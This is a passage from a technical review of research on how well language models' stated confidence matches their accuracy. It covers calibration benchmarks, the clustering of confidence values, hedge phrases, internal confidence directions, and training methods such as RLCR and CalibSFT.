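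Hard and easy tests usually differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one in which only the difficulty changes. In LifeEval, the model learns a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability:

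$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s).$$

Here $k$ is the guess and $r$ is the permitted error in years. $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that a person of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Stated confidence can therefore be compared with a known probability for each question, rather than with a single right-or-wrong mark.

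When a guess had to be within one year to count as correct, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but 9.6% of their guesses were correct. When the guess could be off by up to 20 years, they stated an average of 80.5%, and 92.0% were correct.

Models trained to reason at length before answering stated their confidence much more accurately than ordinary chat models. Both groups guessed about equally well, with average true probabilities of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, but their average stated confidence was 53.5% and 66.5% respectively. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. Its confidence stayed around 80% almost regardless of the permitted error, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

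Some models may have seen the life tables in training. The difficulty of a LifeEval question is also easy to judge, because a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one, while a question about an obscure fact contains no such clue.

### Reasoning models on obscure facts and long searches

Reasoning models look much less well calibrated on obscure facts. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025, on five benchmarks. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. This hurt calibration little on two older benchmarks, where they got over 90% of the questions right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once, every model got less than 40% right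 and was poorly calibrated.

All four models tended to have lower calibration error on benchmarks where they were more accurate, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. Each correlation is based on only five benchmarks, but the pattern is what one would expect from models whose confidence stays high regardless of their accuracy. A model's good calibration on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will be well calibrated on a difficult one.

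Mei and colleagues varied how much Claude and o3-mini reasoned and found that more reasoning improved calibration on average, although their paper's abstract states that the models become more overconfident as they reason for longer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and calibration error grew. The models also became more confident in answers that were wrong at every level of effort. Extra reasoning seems to help when the model can work out the answer, but when the model lacks a fact it needs, more reasoning mostly raises its confidence.

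Asking a model to critique the reasoning behind an answer can reduce overconfidence. In one example, a model dated an artist's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When researchers gave the reasoning to a model in a fresh session and asked it to find flaws, the confidence dropped to 20%. Across the three hardest benchmarks, this review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

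*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six newer models in September 2026 on work like a junior financial analyst's. The models had to search a folder of invented documents and combine facts from several of them. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers at 90% confidence or above. It stated 98.5% on average and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5's answers in the same band averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time. With irrelevant documents added, its answers in that band averaged 93.5% confidence and were right 88.9% of the time. Fable 5's stated confidence was less accurate in the 80–89% band, where its answers were right about 65% of the time in both conditions.

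These figures rest on 41 questions, each asked three times, and the automatic marking counted some correct answers as wrong because of their formatting, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". The true gap for GPT-5.6-sol is therefore probably smaller than 16 points. Some results depend heavily on the marking. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but under a provisional re-marking the share was about half.

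### A scale of 101 values, of which models use a few

Part of the trouble is in the number itself. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three favourites covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases. Those answers were right 79% of the time, barely more than its 78% over all answers, so its "100" looks more like a default than a judgement. (The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, which is hard to square with those two figures.)

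If a model states only a few different confidence values, readers can sort its answers roughly but can't set a fine threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states only 85%, 95% or 100% confidence. It is right on 12 of the 20 answers it gives 85%, 51 of the 60 it gives 95%, and 19 of the 20 it gives 100%.

| Accept answers stated at | Answers accepted | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
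| 85% or more | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| 95% or more | 80 | 70 | 87.5% |
| 100% | 20 | 19 | 95% |

A receiver who needs 90% accuracy has to reject 80 answers, because no threshold gives a result between the second row and the third. Moving the threshold from 96% to 99% doesn't change which answers are accepted. A person with time to check 30 answers can use the signal to choose only the 20 at 85%, and has to pick the other ten at random from 60 tied answers. If a finer signal could split those 60 into 30 with 28 right and 30 with 23 right, the receiver could accept 50 answers at 94% accuracy.

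Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same problem in real data. When Qwen3-32B classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

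Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each place, and the method takes the average that those probabilities imply:

$$\hat p = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d),$$

with the result in percent. Take two answers that both come with a written "95". In both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which contributes 4 points. If the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, the total is 89.5 + 4 = 93.5. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it is 87 + 4 = 91. The written numbers were tied, and the weighted ones aren't.

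On the film reviews, the method produced 630 distinct confidence values instead of eight, and the receiver could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve measures how accurate the remaining answers are as the receiver rejects more of the least confident ones. Across four datasets, the method raised this area from 0.713 to 0.736. AUROC improved by only 0.9 points, and calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore mainly separates answers that would otherwise have the same confidence, and does little to reduce overconfidence. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return.

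The same paper shows how published comparisons can hide the problem. Researchers often join the points of the accuracy-rejection curve with straight lines, which assumes a receiver can choose any trade-off between two thresholds. A receiver can choose only the trade-offs at the points themselves. Drawing the curve in steps to reflect this lowered the scores of methods based on stated confidence by 0.7 to 4.5 points.

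A simpler remedy is to change the scale. Dai and Wang compared scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They scored each by how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how good the model was at the task (1 means nothing is lost). The 0–20 scale scored highest for all seven models in this comparison. The gains over 0–100 were modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, but they persisted when Dai and Wang changed the prompt wording and the randomness of the output.

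Some of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts a confidence as high if it is above a fixed cut-off of 90% or 95% of the scale. On a 0–10 scale, only a 10 is above either cut-off, but on a 0–20 scale, both 19 and 20 are above the 90% cut-off.

Changing the scale did not stop models from favoring high, round numbers. When Dai and Wang offered a scale from 60 to 100, the answers clustered even closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a deliberately unusual scale from 3 to 38, most answers were still multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the scale 21% of the time.

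A confidence score can be well calibrated and still hardly depend on the answer it describes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence across 11 models. Most gave similar scores to two answers with the same meaning, as they should, but their scores also changed too little when the meaning changed.

### Whether "fairly certain" keeps its meaning

Hedge words avoid the clustering of stated percentages around 95%, and people use them naturally. A program could use a model's hedge words even if they didn't mean what a human reader would take them to mean. If answers marked "fairly certain" were consistently right 65% of the time, the program could look up that figure in a table.

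Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, built such tables for seven models on seven question sets, including yes-or-no trivia, school mathematics, medicine and law. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times on one set of trivia questions and was right 20 times, so the table entry is 64.5%. The entries were off by an average of 8 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 18 on questions from a different set. Numbers that the models stated directly were off by 17.

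The first of those comparisons favors the phrases, because their table comes from marked answers to the same kind of question, while the numbers had no such correction. A fairer reading is that a phrase with a table is accurate on the kind of question the table came from and no better than a raw number on other kinds. The ranking of the phrases from least to most accurate also varied between question sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between one set's ranking and another's.

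Accuracy isn't quite the right test of what a confidence phrase means, because answers marked "fairly certain" will be right less often on a harder exam even if the phrase always goes with the same inner state. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore compared phrases with the model's consistency. They sampled further responses to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original sentence. They then averaged this share over all the sentences containing a phrase to get the phrase's "marker internal confidence".

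The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets covering a wide range of tasks. The meaning of a phrase still shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the value assigned to a phrase based on one task differed from the model's consistency by 0.11 on the same task and by 0.26 on a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on unfamiliar tasks, 0.12, but its phrases also differed very little from one another in meaning, which can be enough to make them stable across tasks.

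For most models, whether an answer is hedged at all is dependable information, but the choice between "likely" and "fairly confident" adds little. Liu and Cohan found a far more consistent ranking of phrases than the earlier study did, with correlations between tasks of 0.68 or more for most models, but they had counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though one small model was unaffected.

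An answer can also mislead by leaving out a caveat it needs. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots and found that several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

### Where stated confidence is useful as it stands

Stated confidence is most dependable for strong recent models on short questions of mixed difficulty, where a receiver can use it to decide which answers to check first. GPT-5.2, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Dai and Wang's questions. Treating the number as a probability is riskier. It is reasonable for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5 on questions like those in Confidence Bench, where the average gap was about seven points, and for reasoning models when the difficulty is clear from the question, as in LifeEval. It is not reasonable for obscure facts, difficult logic, or small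 models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Low confidence ratings deserve more attention than high ones. When Sánchez's models searched the full folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave only five answers a confidence below 90%, and four were wrong. Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and five were wrong. Checking those answers would have been worthwhile, but it would have caught only four of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 errors, because the other 22 had a confidence of 90% or more.

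A receiver with a record of graded answers can correct the stated confidence, for example by treating GPT-5.2's "95" as 85%. This works as long as the questions stay similar. Sánchez also gave the models a simple chart-reading quiz, on which GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. A correction learned from that quiz would have barely changed the model's numbers, but in the document search, its answers with almost the same stated confidence were right 83% of the time.

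## What stated confidence tracks inside the model

A correction learned from one kind of question can fail on another, partly because it adjusts the stated number without accounting for what produced it. With open-weight models, researchers can read and alter the internal activations to trace where a stated "95%" comes from. Their results suggest that much of the number comes from a judgement the model forms right after its answer, and that this judgement is tied more closely to whether the model would keep the answer than to whether the answer is right. Training can bring the number closer to the true chance that the answer is right, but it works best on questions like those in the training data.

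### Reading and steering a direction

A hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, one for each number, and the hidden state's value along that direction is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$. To find a direction that tracks accuracy, researchers train a linear probe to predict from $\mathbf{h}$ how often the model gets each question right, and use the probe's weights as the direction.

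Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this for three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, which gave a success rate per question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading along the best direction had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate, although the prompt had asked only for an answer and never mentioned confidence. Miao and Ungar then fitted a second set of weights to predict the confidence the model stated when a different prompt asked for it. They compared the two directions by their cosine,

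$$\cos(\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{w}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}_2\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, about what two random directions would give in so large a space.

The two readings could still be related. Suppose one uses only the first number in the hidden state and the other only the second. The cosine is 0, but if both numbers tend to be high on easy questions, the readings will rise and fall together. The result does show that the model's stated confidence isn't simply a readout of a single "how likely am I to be right" direction.

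Steering tests whether a direction affects the output. Miao and Ungar asked for confidence in 11 ways, from very cautious to very bold. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state behind low numbers from the average behind high ones, then averaged these differences over questions to get a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$. Because each difference comes from a single question, its subject and difficulty largely cancel out. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of the vector to the hidden state:

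$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}.$$

On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 45% without steering, and 18% and 86% with steering at $\alpha = -0.75$ and $\alpha = 0.75$ respectively. Steering vectors built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and exam questions, though only slightly in Qwen2.5-7B.

To correct the stated confidence, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy direction to set a target for each question, then chose the value of $\alpha$ that had produced that number on average across the validation questions. Calibration error on the mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These figures average 50 confidence statements per question, so a single reply would be noisier. The steered number restates the probe's reading,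 which a system with access to the hidden states could pass on directly.

The study's other main result is harder to interpret. Miao and Ungar computed one direction for confidence and one for accuracy from differences in average hidden states. The cosine between the two was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem together. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination". But their combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the reversal may come from the instructions.

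The direction for stated confidence doesn't seem to depend much on the scale used to state it. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a 0–9 scale, a 1–100 scale and the words "low", "medium" and "high" on competition mathematics. In all three models tested, the scales ranked points in the reasoning almost identically, with average correlations of at least 0.93.

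### When the model forms the number

When a prompt asks for confidence after the answer, the model could work out the number then, from the question and answer, or retrieve a judgement it had already formed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. A model's state at any token depends only on the text up to that token. The line break after the answer comes before the request for confidence, so any confidence signal there must have formed without that request.

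In one experiment, the researchers copied the state at this line break from a question on which the model had stated low confidence into a run where it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. Copying a state between two high-confidence questions had a much smaller effect, and copying the state at the next token had no such effect.

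Kumaran and colleagues also prevented the token that produces the confidence number from reading earlier parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the numbers, no more than a control did, while blocking access to the line break changed about 21%. The number therefore depends partly on a judgement stored beside the answer, but nearly four-fifths of the numbers stayed the same even when the line break was blocked. So they describe storing and retrieving this judgement as the main route, though not necessarily the only one.

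The stored judgement is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

Something also raises the stated confidence between the model's judgement and its output. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied wrong answers in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, changed nothing else, and compared the activations. They focused on cases where this swap sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, an odd effect, since the answer was now correct.

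The comparison pointed to a small group of components in the middle and later layers, at least 80% of them shared across different question sets. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. In further tests, this group responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) similarly describes high certainty as the network's default, which a small group of features has to override before the model expresses doubt. If those features respond too weakly, the model keeps its confident wording.

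Weakening the components reduces overconfidence but can remove information. On questions about obscure facts, Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.570. When Zhao and colleagues steered the components at moderate strength, ECE fell to 0.063 and the Brier score was 0.146. When they overwrote them completely, ECE was lower, at 0.018, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stated confidence must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even though its average improved.

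### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked what the stored judgement is about. The experiment borrows its design from studies of rats that choose between two options and then decide whether to wait for a reward. The model answers a question and states its confidence, with no mention of what comes next. Later it sees its answer again and either commits, in which case the answer goes to an imaginary user, or abstains, in which case the user gets "I don't know". Each confidence signal then has two things to predict, and the difference is

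$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive value means the signal predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts whether the answer was right. The main test used four models without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | Stated confidence (ten phrases) | Token probability of the answer |
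|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness, range | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Median $\Delta$ | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| AUROC for correctness after removing what the two signals share, median | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AUROC for abstention after removing what they share, median | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence predicted the decision clearly better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, and they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 gave much the same result as confidence stated in phrases, with a median difference of +0.20.

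The difference alone proves little, because perfectly calibrated confidence can produce it. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and 60% on the other half, is right at exactly those rates, and abstains whenever it has stated 60%. Its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1.00 but correctness with an AUROC of 0.70, so $\Delta$ is 0.30.

The last two rows of the table are therefore the more important evidence. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have been mostly noise and should not have predicted abstention.

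Hidden states in Gemma 4 provide similar evidence. A probe on the state just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66, and the two probe directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). Steering along the part of the confidence direction not shared with token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained.

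One could object that the decision to commit to an answer is itself a kind of self-report. A model with a mistaken belief about its answer would both state high confidence and commit, so its confidence would match its decision better than either matches the facts. The number would then still be an estimate of correctness, but a poor one. Kumaran's claim is compatible with this reading, since it concerns what the number predicts best and allows that the number may be a subjective estimate. Which reading is right matters little in practice to a receiver.

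In either case, a high number is mainly evidence that the model would keep its answer. A receiver shouldn't read "90%" as a one-in-ten chance of error without a record of graded answers to similar questions. If a system accepts an answer only when the model states high confidence and then declines an offer to abstain, the two checks largely overlap and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

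The models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so stated confidence has some value as a warning. Token probabilities are not always a better substitute. In four reasoning models, $\Delta$ for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 tests, with a median of +0.16, but stated confidence was better than the answer's token probability at picking out right answers in four of the seven tests that allowed a comparison. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer by the time it writes it, and the doubt appears earlier in the reasoning.

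### Why a Brier reward favours the honest number

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution and the stated confidence counts for nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the method described earlier that subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. They call it RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is

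$$\mathbb{E}\big[z-(c-z)^2\big] = p - \big[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\big] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $c = p$, so stating any other confidence lowers the average score. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

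Some scoring rules that reward honestly stated confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 50% answer would earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5$, or about −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model could score higher by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Under the ordinary reward, which scores only correctness, ECE was 0.37 and stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). RLCR brought ECE down to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). Across six other question sets, ECE was 0.40 before either kind of training. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, but the ordinary reward raised it to 0.46, making the model's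 stated confidence worse on unfamiliar questions.

A model can also learn from the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probabilities $q_i$ that the model gives to each of the numbers 0 to 100 at the point where it states its confidence. The loss is the average Brier penalty over all of them:

$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, z) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

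This score is lowest on average when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, for example "67" if the chance is two in three. The method needs one graded answer per question and no separate estimate of the correct confidence.

Training with ConfTuner on a single question set cut the average ECE over five sets from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and didn't change on school mathematics. In theory, the method can also make ties harder to break, because a model that puts all its probability on one number leaves a receiver no spread across the digits to use.

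### Training needs low numbers to work with

A reward can make honesty the best policy without the model ever finding that policy. The earlier finding that RLCR lowered ECE in an 8-billion-parameter model without raising AUROC is an example, and Wang and colleagues explain it with a short calculation. Reinforcement learning rewards only the numbers that the model actually tries. If the model states the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push towards or away from that number is

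$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for the number, $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $J$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might state.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but it states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 40% the other time. Training then pushes it towards 40% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each number half the time. Real models start out close to this. In the three that Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

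Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for a response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model succeeds in 20 of the 50 attempts, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, which average 40% across the 50 attempts. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at each target value, so the model trains on low numbers as often as high ones.

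With this preparation, all five reinforcement-learning methods tested had lower calibration error (ECE) and better discrimination (AUROC). For RLCR, ECE fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. AUROC rose less, from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. With the preparation but no reinforcement learning afterwards, AUROC on other subjects fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

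Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, ran into the same problem by accident in an experiment on Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.55. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, convert the number of right answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%, and train the model to state that target. The plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

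That filter removed nearly all the low targets. The model learned to state 95% confidence regardless of the question, AUROC fell to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment failed by the rules set in advance.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.50. But the model now used only two numbers in practice, 5% and 95%, probably because it had got most of the training questions right either every time or never. Answers at 95% were right 77% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22% of the time. A receiver could use these numbers to sort answers into two groups, but not as probabilities. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, and on exam questions from outside the training data AUROC reached only 0.62. The second training was unplanned and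 came after the planned result was known, so it needs repeating on other models.

### What trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

Better scores don't reveal what the model has learned to detect. A model trained on its own record could learn which subjects it is bad at, or it could learn to notice when it has no clear favourite among the possible answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two in ten open models. They trained each model to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then compared the prediction with the model's actual accuracy and with its consistency,

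$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it spreads its choices evenly.

Accuracy and consistency usually go together, but not when the model makes the same mistake every time. If it gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

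On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties absent from the training data, it followed consistency more closely (0.94, against 0.81 for accuracy), and the model predicted high accuracy for many questions that it reliably got wrong. Confidence also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on medicine or general science.

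Early in training, the models learned to state higher confidence when their answers were more consistent, and this carried over to every subject. They learned to match their confidence to their accuracy later, and this did not carry far beyond the training questions. On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence therefore tends to miss the errors that a model makes every time, much as semantic entropy does.

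After training, Yax and colleagues measured confidence with a probe rather than testing stated numbers, and the trained models could no longer answer questions. The results therefore concern what this kind of training extracts from fairly small models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning first might reveal doubt that a model's consistent answers hide.

### Whether training teaches a model to say where it is weak

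All these training methods compare a number with a right-or-wrong mark, so they share the limit of the usual scores. A model trained with RLCR gets the same reward for "60%" whether or not the real weakness appears in its written analysis. CalibSFT separates the number from the reasons even further, because on wrong solutions it trains only the confidence, to keep the model from imitating faulty reasoning. The model learns to put a low number after a bad argument without learning to explain what is wrong with it.

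RLCR could still improve explanations indirectly. Its models answer, write an analysis of their uncertainty, and then state their confidence as a number. Reinforcement learning makes all the text that led to a high reward more likely, and an analysis that finds the real weakness in an answer should earn a higher reward by making the number more accurate. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on familiar questions and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar ones, so the analysis seems to help calibration.

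But an analysis can improve the number even if it shows only that the question is hard. When Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer, the resulting numbers usually differed very little. This could be because every analysis identified the same weak spot, or because the number hardly depended on the content of the analysis.

For mathematics, one version of the model also trained on 500 example analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, before the reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the examples. This comes closest to teaching a model to describe its doubts, but the examples were another model's assessments of where a solution was weak, and the test again measured how well the stated confidence predicted errors.

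These experiments are good evidence that training can teach a model to state more accurately how likely it is to be wrong, at least on familiar kinds of question. None of them shows that the model learns to identify the weak step in its reasoning or the cause of its doubt. Teaching that directly would require a training signal that marks the step or the cause as well as the final answer.

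## Whether written explanations name the real source of doubt

When asked, a model will produce an explanation of its doubts that usually reads well, even if nobody has trained it to find them. But a reader who wants to act on the explanation needs it to identify what made this particular model's answer uncertain.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them do something such as make a better decision, and faithful if it matches the process behind the model's output. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they need evidence from the model to judge faithfulness. Sun warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in an answer and mislead them about why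 the model gave it.

Faithfulness also differs from calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls a statement of uncertainty faithful when its wording matches the model's own state for the particular answer. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a contradictory one. A model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, and says it is sure, is therefore faithful but wrong. The paper calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that faithfulness is attainable because it doesn't require the model to detect its own errors.

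Researchers have no answer key for why a model was unsure, so they test an explanation by checking predictions that follow from it. An accurate description of a model's doubt should help a reader predict what else the model might answer. If an explanation attributes the doubt to part of the input, changing that part should change the doubt.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether models can describe the range of answers they would give if someone asked the same question many times. Let $A$ be a set of sampled answers, $S$ a written summary of them and $B$ one further answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if

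$$I(A;B) = I(S;B),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, the summary must help a reader predict the next answer exactly as well as the samples do. A summary falls short if it omits an answer the model might give, adds one it wouldn't give, or misstates how likely each one is.

Kirchhof and colleagues turn this definition into a test that uses missing words. They take a new answer from the model and hide one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901". A second model, the judge, predicts the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two predictions should match.

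In the paper's illustration, the judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the samples. The gap between the two predictions is their 1-Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. It is 0.10 here if every word counts as equally far from every other. The SelfReflect score is the average of these distances,

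$$m = \mathbb{E}\Big[W_1\big(p_J(B_i \mid q, S, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid q, A, B_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $B_i$ is the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ is the rest of the answer and $p_J$ is the judge's prediction. The average covers the content words of 50 new answers to each question, for 1,000 questions from each of three sets of factual questions. Lower is better.

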